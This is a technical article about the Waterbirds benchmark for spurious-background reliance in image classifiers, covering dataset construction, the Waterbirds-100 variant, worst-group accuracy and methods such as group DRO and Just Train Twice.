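# Waterbirds-100 and its reversed variant: testing whether image classifiers rely on the background or the bird

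## How the Waterbirds images are made and divided into groups

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs for testing image classifiers, which are programs that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Each composite combines a bird from one photograph with a landscape from another, and the classifier has to answer "waterbird" or "landbird". Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a paper that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2020, built the set to study a specific failure: a classifier can name the bird correctly while looking only at the scene behind it. ("Looking at" is shorthand. The question is which pixels the answer depends on.)

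Ordinary photographs are bad at exposing this failure because people mostly photograph ducks on water and woodpeckers near trees. A classifier that had learned only that open water means a waterbird would do well on its training photographs, and on new photographs from the same source, because both follow this pattern. Telling it apart from a classifier that relies on the bird requires images that break the pattern, such as a duck in a forest.

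The background in this task is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to identify. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several other examples from earlier work. Most of ImageNet's butterfly pictures also show flowers, and pneumonia detectors have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave visible in their chest X-rays. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Researchers have also run a reversed setting, in which the task is to name the scene and the bird is the spurious cue.

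In Waterbirds-95, the original dataset, about 95% of the training birds of each class appear against a matching background (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds), while in Waterbirds-100 all of them do.

### The network and its training

Waterbirds experiments usually use ResNet-50, a neural network with about fifty layers, as the classifier. It applies small filters to the image, layer after layer, and turns the result into one score for each class. The filters are made of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the network scores labelled examples correctly.

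Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training images:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Every image has the same weight in the sum. The formula has no term for birds or backgrounds, so the network can use any feature that lowers the average loss, even one the labeler didn't intend.

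A few thousand images are not enough to train a ResNet-50 from scratch, so researchers start with one already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, and then continue training it on Waterbirds. The first stage is called ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped it and started from random parameters, accuracy on the worst-performing group in the Waterbirds-95 test set fell from 74.9% to 6.9%, which they attributed to the small training set. A typical Waterbirds result therefore reflects how a pretrained network weighs its existing object and scene features for a new two-way classification, much more than what a network would learn from Waterbirds alone.

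### From two photographs to one composite

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs covering 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that show the bird.

Appendix C.1 of the paper by Sagawa and colleagues gives the recipe. First they sort the species into two classes. A bird is a waterbird if it belongs to one of these kinds:

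- seabirds: albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern;
- waterfowl: gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon.

All other birds in CUB are labeled landbirds, and they form the much larger class. The label depends only on the species, so a gull photographed in a car park is a waterbird. The second list includes guillemots, which are seabirds, and grebes and loons, which are not strictly waterfowl. This doesn't affect the labels, because both lists belong to the waterbird class.

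The backgrounds come from Places, a database of about ten million photographs sorted by type of location. Water backgrounds come from two Places categories, ocean and natural lake, and land backgrounds come from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. Because every land background is a forest, a classifier only needs to tell trees from open water to separate the two kinds of background.

Then comes the pasting. Write b for the bird photograph, s for the scene and m for the mask, which is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The composite is

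x = m · b + (1 − m) · s

with the multiplication done separately at each pixel. Inside the outline the composite keeps the CUB photograph, and outside it the Places photograph takes over, so the bird's original surroundings drop out. Since the mask comes with the bird, the experimenter also knows exactly where in the finished image the bird is. That turns out to be useful later, for checking which region a classifier's answer depends on and for training it to depend on one region rather than the other.

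The last step, assigning each bird a land or water scene, creates the spurious cue. In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the rest the opposite background. Along with the data, they published the script that generates it, which has options for changing the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups. Other researchers used that script to make Waterbirds-100 and milder variants. Kirichenko and colleagues, for instance, also made a balanced training set by replacing as few backgrounds as they could in the 95% version until bird and scene matched only half the time.

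Waterbirds divides its images into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for choosing settings such as the length of training, and a test set for the final score. It keeps CUB's official split between training and test photographs, and sets aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. The same species appear in the training and test sets, so the classifier is tested on new photographs of the kinds of bird it was trained on.

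### The four groups

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four combinations. In the notation of Sagawa and colleagues, y is the label (here the bird type), a is the spurious attribute (here the background), and a group is one pair (a, y). The numbering below follows Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*:

- G1: landbird on land
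- G2: landbird on water
- G3: waterbird on land
- G4: waterbird on water

Bird and background agree in G1 and G4, the matched groups, and disagree in G2 and G3, the conflict groups. Much of the literature uses other names. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) call the matched groups the majority and the conflict groups the minority. Those names are accurate for the Waterbirds-95 training set, but they fit poorly for the test set, where each conflict group is as large as the matched group of the same bird type, and for a Waterbirds-100 training set, which has no conflict images.

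The group numbering also varies between papers. Kirichenko and colleagues reverse it, making waterbirds on water the first group and landbirds on land the fourth. However, they list the training sizes in the opposite order, as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057. The 3,498 images are landbirds on land, which outnumber the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water by more than three to one, though a reader who follows their numbering would swap the two.

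The table's sizes for Waterbirds-95, for the first Waterbirds-100 column and for the validation and test sets come from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). The second Waterbirds-100 column is calculated from the standard sizes.

| Group | Waterbirds-95, training | Waterbirds-100, training (Petryk and colleagues) | Waterbirds-100, training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation | Test |
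|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, landbird on land (matched) | 3,498 | 3,694 | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| G2, landbird on water (conflict) | 184 | 0 | 0 | 466 | 2,255 |
| G3, waterbird on land (conflict) | 56 | 0 | 0 | 133 | 642 |
| G4, waterbird on water (matched) | 1,057 | 1,101 | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 4,795 | 4,555 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Petryk and colleagues give a total of 1,119 validation images in their text, but the group sizes they list add up to 1,199. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) report 1,199 for the same four group sizes in *ExMap*, so 1,119 is almost certainly a mistake.

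The Waterbirds-95 column shows that the conflict images have little weight in standard training. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, and G3 has only 56, or 1.2% of the terms in the sum that training minimises. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set. The other 5% of images are the only evidence in the data that the background is the wrong cue, and Waterbirds-100 has no such images.

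### Why the test set looks different from the training set

In the test set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds are on land backgrounds and the rest are on water, so the background gives no information about the type of bird. The validation set is split the same way, except that its odd number of landbirds divides into 467 and 466.

Sagawa and colleagues say they did this because, with the training proportions, the rare groups would be too small to measure accuracy reliably. The test set contains 1,284 waterbirds, of which 642 are on land (G3). If only 5% were on land, G3 would have about 64 images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). In one of their comparisons, Sagawa and colleagues report that a classifier with standard training gets 63.7% of G3 right. At that accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 642 images and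 about 6 points with 64. Waterbirds results are usually reported as accuracy on the worst group, which is usually G3, so an error of 6 points would be larger than many of the differences between methods that researchers want to detect.

The test set is balanced by background but not by bird type. Of its 5,794 images, 2,897 have land backgrounds and 2,897 have water backgrounds, but 4,510 show landbirds and only 1,284 show waterbirds. Landbirds therefore make up 78% of the test set, much as in training. G1 and G2 are each three and a half times the size of G3 or G4, so any score that counts all test images equally mostly measures performance on landbirds.

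### Two datasets with the name Waterbirds-100

Two research groups removed the conflict images from the training set, and they did it in different ways.

Petryk and colleagues reran the generation script to place every training bird on its matching background. This removes no birds from the training set, so the total stays at 4,795. For example, a mallard that stood in a bamboo forest in Waterbirds-95 is now on a lake. The class sizes shift slightly, from 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds to 3,694 and 1,101. Petryk and colleagues do not explain this difference of twelve images. Either the labels of a few birds changed or the printed table has a small error. A new random draw of the validation set is an unlikely cause, because it should also have changed the validation counts, which are identical for both versions. Twelve images out of 4,795 are too few to affect any conclusion.

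Kirichenko and colleagues generated their own copy of the 95% dataset and simply removed the conflict images from its training set. With the standard group sizes, this leaves 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images. They do not report a count, so theirs may differ by a few.

The two training sets differ by about 240 birds, roughly 5% of each class, and losing so few is unlikely to have a large effect by itself. The backgrounds can also differ, because both research groups ran the script afresh and it picks scenes at random. The same bird can therefore have a different lake behind it in each version. This is also true of the test images, so two papers reporting a Waterbirds-100 score may have tested their classifiers on different images.

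The training settings differ much more than the data do. For their Waterbirds-100 runs, Petryk and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data, without random cropping or flipping, and with a weight decay (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) of 0.00001. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 50 passes, with random crops and flips, and with a weight decay of 0.01, a thousand times stronger. Such choices can change Waterbirds scores substantially. In a separate set of runs on Waterbirds-95, Kirichenko and colleagues raised the weight decay tenfold and kept the other listed settings the same, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. They report no spread over repeated runs for the second figure, so its exact value is uncertain, but a drop of about fifty percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

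For these reasons, a gap of a few points between Waterbirds-100 scores from different papers is weak evidence of a difference between the classifiers. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable because every classifier was given the same composites.

Papers that share the same images can use them differently. Rao and colleagues took the files that Petryk and colleagues had published but kept only the matched groups G1 and G4 in the validation set, which leaves 600 images according to the printed sizes. They were worried about leakage, because an experimenter can use a validation set containing waterbirds in forests to find out which settings handle such images, which would be impossible with only matched images. Sagawa and colleagues had acknowledged that a typical application would not have a balanced validation set, but they used one so that they could compare training methods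 under stable settings. Using one with Waterbirds-95 is a modest concession, since the training set already contains some conflict images. With Waterbirds-100, the validation set is the only place where an experimenter could see a conflict image before the final test.

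## Worst-group accuracy and how it differs from average accuracy

The accuracy of a classifier f on a group g is the share of that group's test images that f labels correctly:

acc(g) = (1/n_g) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The sum runs over the n_g test images in the group, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the smallest of the four results:

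WGA = min over g of acc(g)

Some papers use error rates instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, define worst-group error as the highest error rate of any group, which is 1 − WGA.

Of the accuracies computed for the four groups, only the lowest is reported, as worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues arrived at this measure by asking how badly a classifier could do if the mix of groups changed after training.

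### Deriving the minimum from a worst case

Standard training aims for a low average loss on images that resemble the training set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts instead from a set 𝒬 of test distributions that might plausibly turn up, and judges a model by its expected loss on the worst of them:

R(θ) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Earlier work usually defined 𝒬 as every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues thought this could be too pessimistic, because a large enough distance includes distributions that nobody expects to encounter, so they limited 𝒬 to mixtures of known groups. If P_g is the distribution of images in group g, a mixture has the form Q = Σ q_g P_g, where the weights q_g are nonnegative and sum to one. For example, a test set made up entirely of waterbirds in forests has q₃ = 1 and all other weights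 equal to zero.

Now let L_g be the expected loss on group g. The expected loss on a mixture is Σ q_g L_g, a weighted average of four numbers. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group. So

max over q of Σ q_g L_g = max over g of L_g

and the worst mixture is simply the worst single group. This holds for any loss. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L_g is the group's error rate and the worst case is 1 − WGA.

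A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 60% gets at least 60% of images right on any mixture of the four groups, apart from sampling error. This holds only if the kinds of images within each group stay the same.

### Three averages with one name

Average accuracy is also a weighted sum of group accuracies, Σ w_g acc(g), but its weights are fixed beforehand. Papers use at least three sets of weights and often call each result "average accuracy".

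Overall accuracy is the fraction of test images classified correctly, so it weights each group by its share of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. They had rebalanced the test set, so overall accuracy would no longer estimate accuracy on new images that follow the training pattern. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weighting. A third option is to average the per-group accuracies with equal weight for all four groups, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call "adjusted accuracy" in *Change is Hard*.

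One classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on Waterbirds-100 to classify the bird shows how far apart these measures can be. It is a B-cos network, a variant of ResNet-50 whose output can be broken down into contributions from individual pixels. With standard training and no guidance about which part of the image to use, it scored 99.4% on G1, 37.2% on G2, 43.4% on G3 and 96.5% on G4, averaged over two runs. The table applies each set of weights to these four scores.

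| Summary | Weight on G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by Waterbirds-100 training set | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 98.7% |
| Weighted by Waterbirds-95 training set | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 95.7% |
| Overall accuracy (test set) | 38.9% | 38.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 68.7% |
| Per-group accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 69.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37.2% |

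The first row can't show whether the network relies on the background, because it gives the conflict groups no weight. The score would still be 98.7% if the network got every conflict image wrong. With the Waterbirds-95 weights, the conflict groups count for 5% in total, and the score is only three points lower.

Overall and per-group accuracy are nearly equal here only because the network does about equally well on the two kinds of bird (68.3% on landbirds and just under 70% on waterbirds, each averaged over both backgrounds). If it did much better on landbirds, its overall accuracy would be higher than its per-group accuracy, because landbirds make up most of the test set.

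Papers do not always specify which average they use, but the group accuracies can show which one it is. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for standard training on Waterbirds-95, with group accuracies of 99.3%, 73.3%, 72.6% and 96.3%. Weighting these by each group's share of the training set gives 97.3%, while the share of all test images classified correctly is 85.9%. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an average of 74.8% for standard training on Waterbirds-100. Unless the network also failed on matched images, that is too low to be an average over those images alone, so it must give the conflict groups substantial weight. Comparing the 97.3% with the 74.8% would therefore mix two kinds of average as well as two datasets.

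*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also measures robustness by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which has the same ambiguity. For the B-cos network, the gap is 61.5 points when the average uses the Waterbirds-100 training weights and 31.5 points when it is the overall accuracy.

### The lowest group and the group named in advance

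Rao and colleagues use "worst group" to mean G3, waterbirds on land, even when another group scores lower. They therefore report the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy as 43.4%, although its accuracy on G2, landbirds on water, is 37.2%.

The name makes sense for Waterbirds-95, where G3 has the fewest training images and usually the lowest accuracy. In Waterbirds-100, G2 and G3 both have no training images, so training counts don't distinguish G3 from G2.

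Reporting accuracy on G3 instead of on the lowest-scoring group can change which of two networks looks better. Rao and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and an 𝒳-DNN, a variant for which one kind of attribution map takes little computation. Without guidance, the ordinary network scores 53.7% on G3, B-cos 43.4% and the 𝒳-DNN 38.6%, a spread of 15 points. Their lowest groups score 39.6%, 37.2% and 38.6%, a spread of 2.4 points, and B-cos is last instead of the 𝒳-DNN. The choice of measure can also affect whether a training method seems to work. One form of model guidance raised the B-cos network's G3 accuracy from 43.4% to 51.1% but left G2 at 37.0%, so its lowest-group accuracy did not improve.

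*Evidential Alignment* adds a third reading. It describes worst-group accuracy both as accuracy on the lowest-performing group and as accuracy on test images whose background was paired with the other class in training. Under the second description, which covers G2 and G3 together, the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy is 38.6%.

Naming a group beforehand has the statistical advantage of not selecting a group that scored lowest by chance. Sometimes the groups' accuracies are too close to rank reliably. In the results of Liu and colleagues, G3 is 0.7 points lower than G2, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so a fresh test set could easily reverse the order. However, a score for a named group is not a worst case, so the derivation above does not apply to it. For example, the B-cos network's 43.4% doesn't bound its accuracy on a test set full of landbirds on water.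 Reporting all four accuracies, as Rao and colleagues do in their appendix, avoids the problem.

### The 2019 result and group DRO

Worst-group accuracy became the usual score for Waterbirds after Sagawa and colleagues showed that a model with high average accuracy could still do poorly on one group. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-95 for 300 epochs with standard settings. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group.

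So the network had fitted all 56 training waterbirds on land, but in a way that did not generalise to new ones. One plausible explanation is that it used the background for most images and memorised the exceptions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which a linear classifier does this, separating most examples by an easy spurious feature and using random noise to memorise the rest.

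Sagawa and colleagues then tried to train directly for the worst case. Their method, group DRO, replaces the average loss with the average loss of the worst training group:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of (1/m_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here m_g is the number of training images in group g, and the sum is over those images. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws images, increases the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the network in proportion to them. Groups on which the network does badly therefore influence it more and more. The method needs a group label for every training image, but none at test time.

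This change of objective may not help on its own. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups. The average loss and the maximum group loss are then both close to zero, so a network trained in the standard way is already nearly optimal for group DRO. The remaining problem is the gap between training and test accuracy, which the formula doesn't include.

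Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything. They either raised the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 or stopped after a single pass over the data. These are their test accuracies on Waterbirds-95:

| Setting | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
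| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping (one pass) | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

When a network can't fit every example, standard training fits the rare groups worst because they contribute little to the average. With the strong penalty, standard training got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. This is why the penalty hurts standard training but helps group DRO.

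The first row doesn't fit the argument as well. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO didn't improve worst-group test accuracy under the usual settings. This is true on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where both methods scored 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO scored almost 17 points higher. Two methods can both reach a training loss near zero and still produce different networks, so the argument shows only that a gain isn't guaranteed.

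Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalised worse. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 for the largest. To make training give small groups more weight, Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√m_g to each group's loss, where m_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

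The worst-group accuracy of standard training depends on tuning and can be much higher than 60.0%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Standard training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds-95, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and group DRO reached 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4, nearly closing the large gap reported in 2019. Yang and colleagues report 69.1% for standard training, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 57.3% from a single run. When a new method beats a 60% baseline, the baseline may simply have been poorly tuned.

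### Objections to the minimum

A minimum is sensitive to noise. If several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured one will tend to be a group that had bad luck, so the measured minimum is on average too low:

E[min over g of measured acc(g)] ≤ min over g of true acc(g)

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this effect for measures of disparity between groups, such as the difference between the best and worst groups. In their simulations, every measure they examined exaggerated the disparity. In a test on census data, an apparent difference in true positive rates between racial and age groups was no longer distinguishable from zero after they corrected for the noise. They correct the variance between groups, so their method can't be applied directly to a minimum such as worst-group accuracy.

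For the Waterbirds test set, this bias is small. If both conflict groups had a true accuracy of 73% and the matched groups were far more accurate, the measured minimum would be about 0.8 points too low on average. It would be about 2.5 points too low in a test set with the training proportions, so balancing the test set removes most of the bias. When it isn't possible to make more images of a rare group, a statistical model can borrow information from the other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that this approach gives reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

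Variation between training runs is a larger problem, and more test images do not reduce it. Yang and colleagues' 69.1% has a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs. With that much variation, a difference of two or three points between methods means little.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the images are grouped, so two worst-group accuracies are comparable only if they use the same groups. Splitting a group in two can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because the accuracy of the whole group lies between those of its parts. If every image were its own group, any classifier that made a single mistake would score zero. The B-cos network's worst-group accuracy is 68.3% when the groups are the two kinds of bird, and 37.2% with the usual four groups.

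Sagawa and colleagues reply that the groups should express what people already know about likely changes. This is easy in Waterbirds because the experimenters chose the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues also tested how much a poor choice of groups harms training. On CelebA, where the spurious cue for hair colour is gender, they replaced group DRO's gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. The network scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training used the right groups and 37.8% for standard training.

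That experiment does not show what happens when the images within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds. Most existing methods then had notably lower worst-group accuracy. This is a limit of the metric, since the guarantee for mixtures assumes that the images within each group do not change.

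Another criticism is that accuracy within a group leaves out precision, the share of images given a label that really belong to that class. Across the many networks they trained, Yang and colleagues found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, fewer than four in ten of the test images that the B-cos network labels "waterbird" show a waterbird, because it mislabels so many landbirds on water. For Waterbirds, readers can calculate precision from the four group accuracies and the group sizes, but not from worst-group accuracy alone.

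Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires group labels. Waterbirds comes with them, but in most datasets people would have to add them by hand. Many newer methods do without group labels in training, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares against by whether they use these labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. The validation-only category can be misleading, because validation labels matter a great deal. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a second network with extra weight on the images that a first network got wrong. It reached 86.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds-95 when they chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. Fairly few validation labels may be enough, though. The method still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation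 set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing the network with the highest accuracy on its worst class instead, which requires no group labels. Over six datasets, not including Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. This method should also be informative on the standard, balanced Waterbirds validation set, even without background labels. It fails on the matched-only validation set of Rao and colleagues, where the worst class is the same as the worst matched group and a network that relies entirely on the background can score close to 100%.

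## What changes when bird and background always agree in training

Every training bird in Waterbirds-100 has a matching background, so a classifier can get all the training labels right by identifying either the bird or the background.

These are not the only two possibilities. A rule based on bird type and background type has to be right on the two matched combinations, but it can give either answer on each of the two conflict combinations. That leaves four rules, all of them perfect on the training set:

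| The rule answers "waterbird" if... | G1 and G4 (matched) | G2, landbird on water | G3, waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the background is water | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| both are true | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| at least one is true | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call such a dataset underspecified. They define the ε-optimal set as all classifiers f, out of those the training procedure could produce, whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε:

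F^ε = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε}

If the loss counts errors, all four rules belong to this set even at ε = 0. Neither more images of the same kind nor a validation set of matched images would remove any of them, because the rules agree on all such images. In Waterbirds-95, the background rule gets all 240 conflict images wrong, and the last two rules get 56 and 184 of them wrong.

### What settles the choice

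Since the training labels don't favour any of these rules, the outcome depends on pretraining, architecture and the details of optimisation. A simplified case shows how. Suppose a pretrained network supplies one feature for the bird and one for the background, and training fits only a linear layer on top. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let a be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let p and q be the strengths of the two features. The classifier answers "waterbird" when this score is positive:

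w₁·p·y + w₂·q·a

In training a always equals y, so the score is (w₁p + w₂q)·y. The loss depends only on the sum in brackets, and many pairs of weights give the same sum. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, changes w₁ in proportion to p and w₂ in proportion to q. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio p : q. On a conflict image a = −y, so the score is proportional to

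(p² − q²)·y

The stronger feature determines the prediction, even though both features predict the training labels perfectly. In real images, feature strength varies because some birds are small and some lakes are hard to make out, so a network can rely on the background in some conflict images and the bird in others. This simple case also leaves out how full training changes the features.

Petryk and colleagues make the same point informally when they say that performance depends on whether the true signal or the biased one is "easier to capture". Several researchers expect the background to be easier, because networks tend to use the simplest cue that works. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) say in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often take up most of the image.

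Their experiments also show that the training procedure matters more when the conflict images are removed. They compared ordinary cropping and flipping with heavier augmentation, which blends training images, pastes patches of one into another and changes colours. With conflict images in the training set, worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9% and 74.3%. Without them, it was 33.4% with ordinary augmentation and 15.9% with heavier augmentation. Roder and Schweighofer had expected heavy augmentation to help, and they suspect that it strengthens the bias towards the background.

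### From the 95% version to the 100% version

Petryk and colleagues trained several classifiers on both versions of Waterbirds, with the same settings for each. The table gives their results for classifiers without guidance about which part of the image to use. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, and the CLIP rows have none.

| Classifier | Worst group, 95% | Worst group, 100% | Per-group, 95% | Per-group, 100% |
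|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 73.07 ± 2.24 | 34.31 ± 7.31 | 86.93 ± 0.46 | 69.83 ± 2.04 |
| ResNet-50, class weighting | 73.66 ± 2.00 | 34.82 ± 6.65 | 86.74 ± 0.54 | 70.50 ± 2.00 |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.03 ± 2.77 | 41.56 ± 6.76 | 86.01 ± 0.70 | 72.20 ± 3.02 |
| Logistic regression on CLIP features | 56.85 | 32.15 | 80.58 | 68.36 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 43.46 | 43.46 | 73.18 | 73.18 |

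The two training sets have the same number of images, and only about 5% of the birds moved to a matching background, yet the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell by 39 points. Per-group accuracy fell by only 17 points because it also averages in the matched groups, where relying on the background does little harm. If the matched groups score close to 100%, the two conflict groups average about 74% in the 95% version and about 40% in the 100% version. The network trained on the 100% version would then usually follow the background when it conflicts with the bird, but still classify many of these images correctly.

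The spread between runs also grew, from about 2 points to about 7 for standard training and class weighting. One would expect this if small random differences between runs affect which cue ends up with more influence. The larger spread makes a single run on Waterbirds-100 a poor guide to how a training method usually performs.

The Attention Branch Network is a ResNet-50 with an added branch that learns which parts of the image to emphasise, without being told where the bird is. Its seven-point advantage over standard training surprised Petryk and colleagues. The results vary enough that this advantage is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that architecture influences which cue a model uses.

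CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. Zero-shot CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. It uses no Waterbirds training images, so removing the conflict images leaves its worst-group accuracy at 43.46%. Logistic regression fits a linear layer to CLIP's fixed image features, using the Waterbirds labels. Its worst-group accuracy is 56.85% in the 95% version, 13 points above zero-shot CLIP, and 32.15% in the 100% version, 11 points below it. Both versions use the same frozen encoder, so the drop comes from how the linear layer weighs the features, not from a loss of information about the bird.

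### Why reweighting does not help

Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues give some training images more weight than others. In Waterbirds-100, this weighting cannot distinguish a classifier that uses the bird from one that uses the background, because if both assign the same probabilities to every training image, their weighted losses are equal whatever the weights. Weighting can still change how training proceeds, but it adds no evidence about which cue is correct.

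Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any training group, but G2 and G3 are now empty, so their average loss is undefined. If the algorithm skips them, only G1 (all the landbirds) and G4 (all the waterbirds) remain, and Group DRO minimises the higher of the two classes' average losses. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size likewise becomes weighting each class by the inverse of its size.

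Class weighting corrects only for the larger number of landbirds. Petryk and colleagues gave each waterbird image a weight of 1 and each landbird image a weight of 1,101/3,694, or about 0.30. The two classes then count equally, but each bird is still on its matching background, and the result is within a point of standard training.

Just Train Twice needs conflict images in the training set, although it doesn't need group labels for them. Its second network is trained with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong, which Liu and colleagues call the error set. On Waterbirds-95, a first network that follows the background gets the conflict images wrong, so they end up in this set. On Waterbirds-100, the same network makes no mistakes, so the error set is empty and the second stage is standard training. Liu and colleagues stop training the first network early so that it doesn't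 fit every image, but on Waterbirds-100 any mistakes it then makes are on matched images. Giving extra weight to an image of a hazy lake that the first network mistook for a forest could even teach the second network to recognise backgrounds better. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to Just Train Twice and to Learning from Failure, a related method that trains its two networks side by side.

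Roder and Schweighofer measured how much such methods lose without conflict images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, which refits the final layer on a set with groups of equal size, fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Standard training did better than both, at 33.4%. In *WASP*, Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with linear classifiers on CLIP features. Standard training reached 43.2% and group DRO 38.9%, with standard deviations of more than five points.

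Lee and colleagues report an apparent exception on their version of the data, which also has no conflict images in training. Standard training scored 7.0% on the worst group, Just Train Twice 26.5% and group DRO 47.1%. But group DRO's average accuracy was only 55.6%, so both of its scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. It also made many errors on matched images. These make up half of the test set, so if it had classified nearly all of them correctly, its average would have been at least 73%. Just Train Twice averaged 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

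### From low accuracy to reliance on the background

Researchers usually take low accuracy on conflict images as a sign that a network relies on the background. This assumes that the network can recognise the bird when no other cue competes with it, that its wrong answers match the background, and that the conflict images are not harder for some other reason.

A network can fail on conflict images because it never learned to tell a gull from a woodpecker and has only the background to use, or because it recognises the bird but the background overrides it. High accuracy on matched images doesn't distinguish these cases, because the background alone is enough to classify those images. Replacing the background with plain grey, as a later section describes, tests more directly whether the network can recognise the bird.

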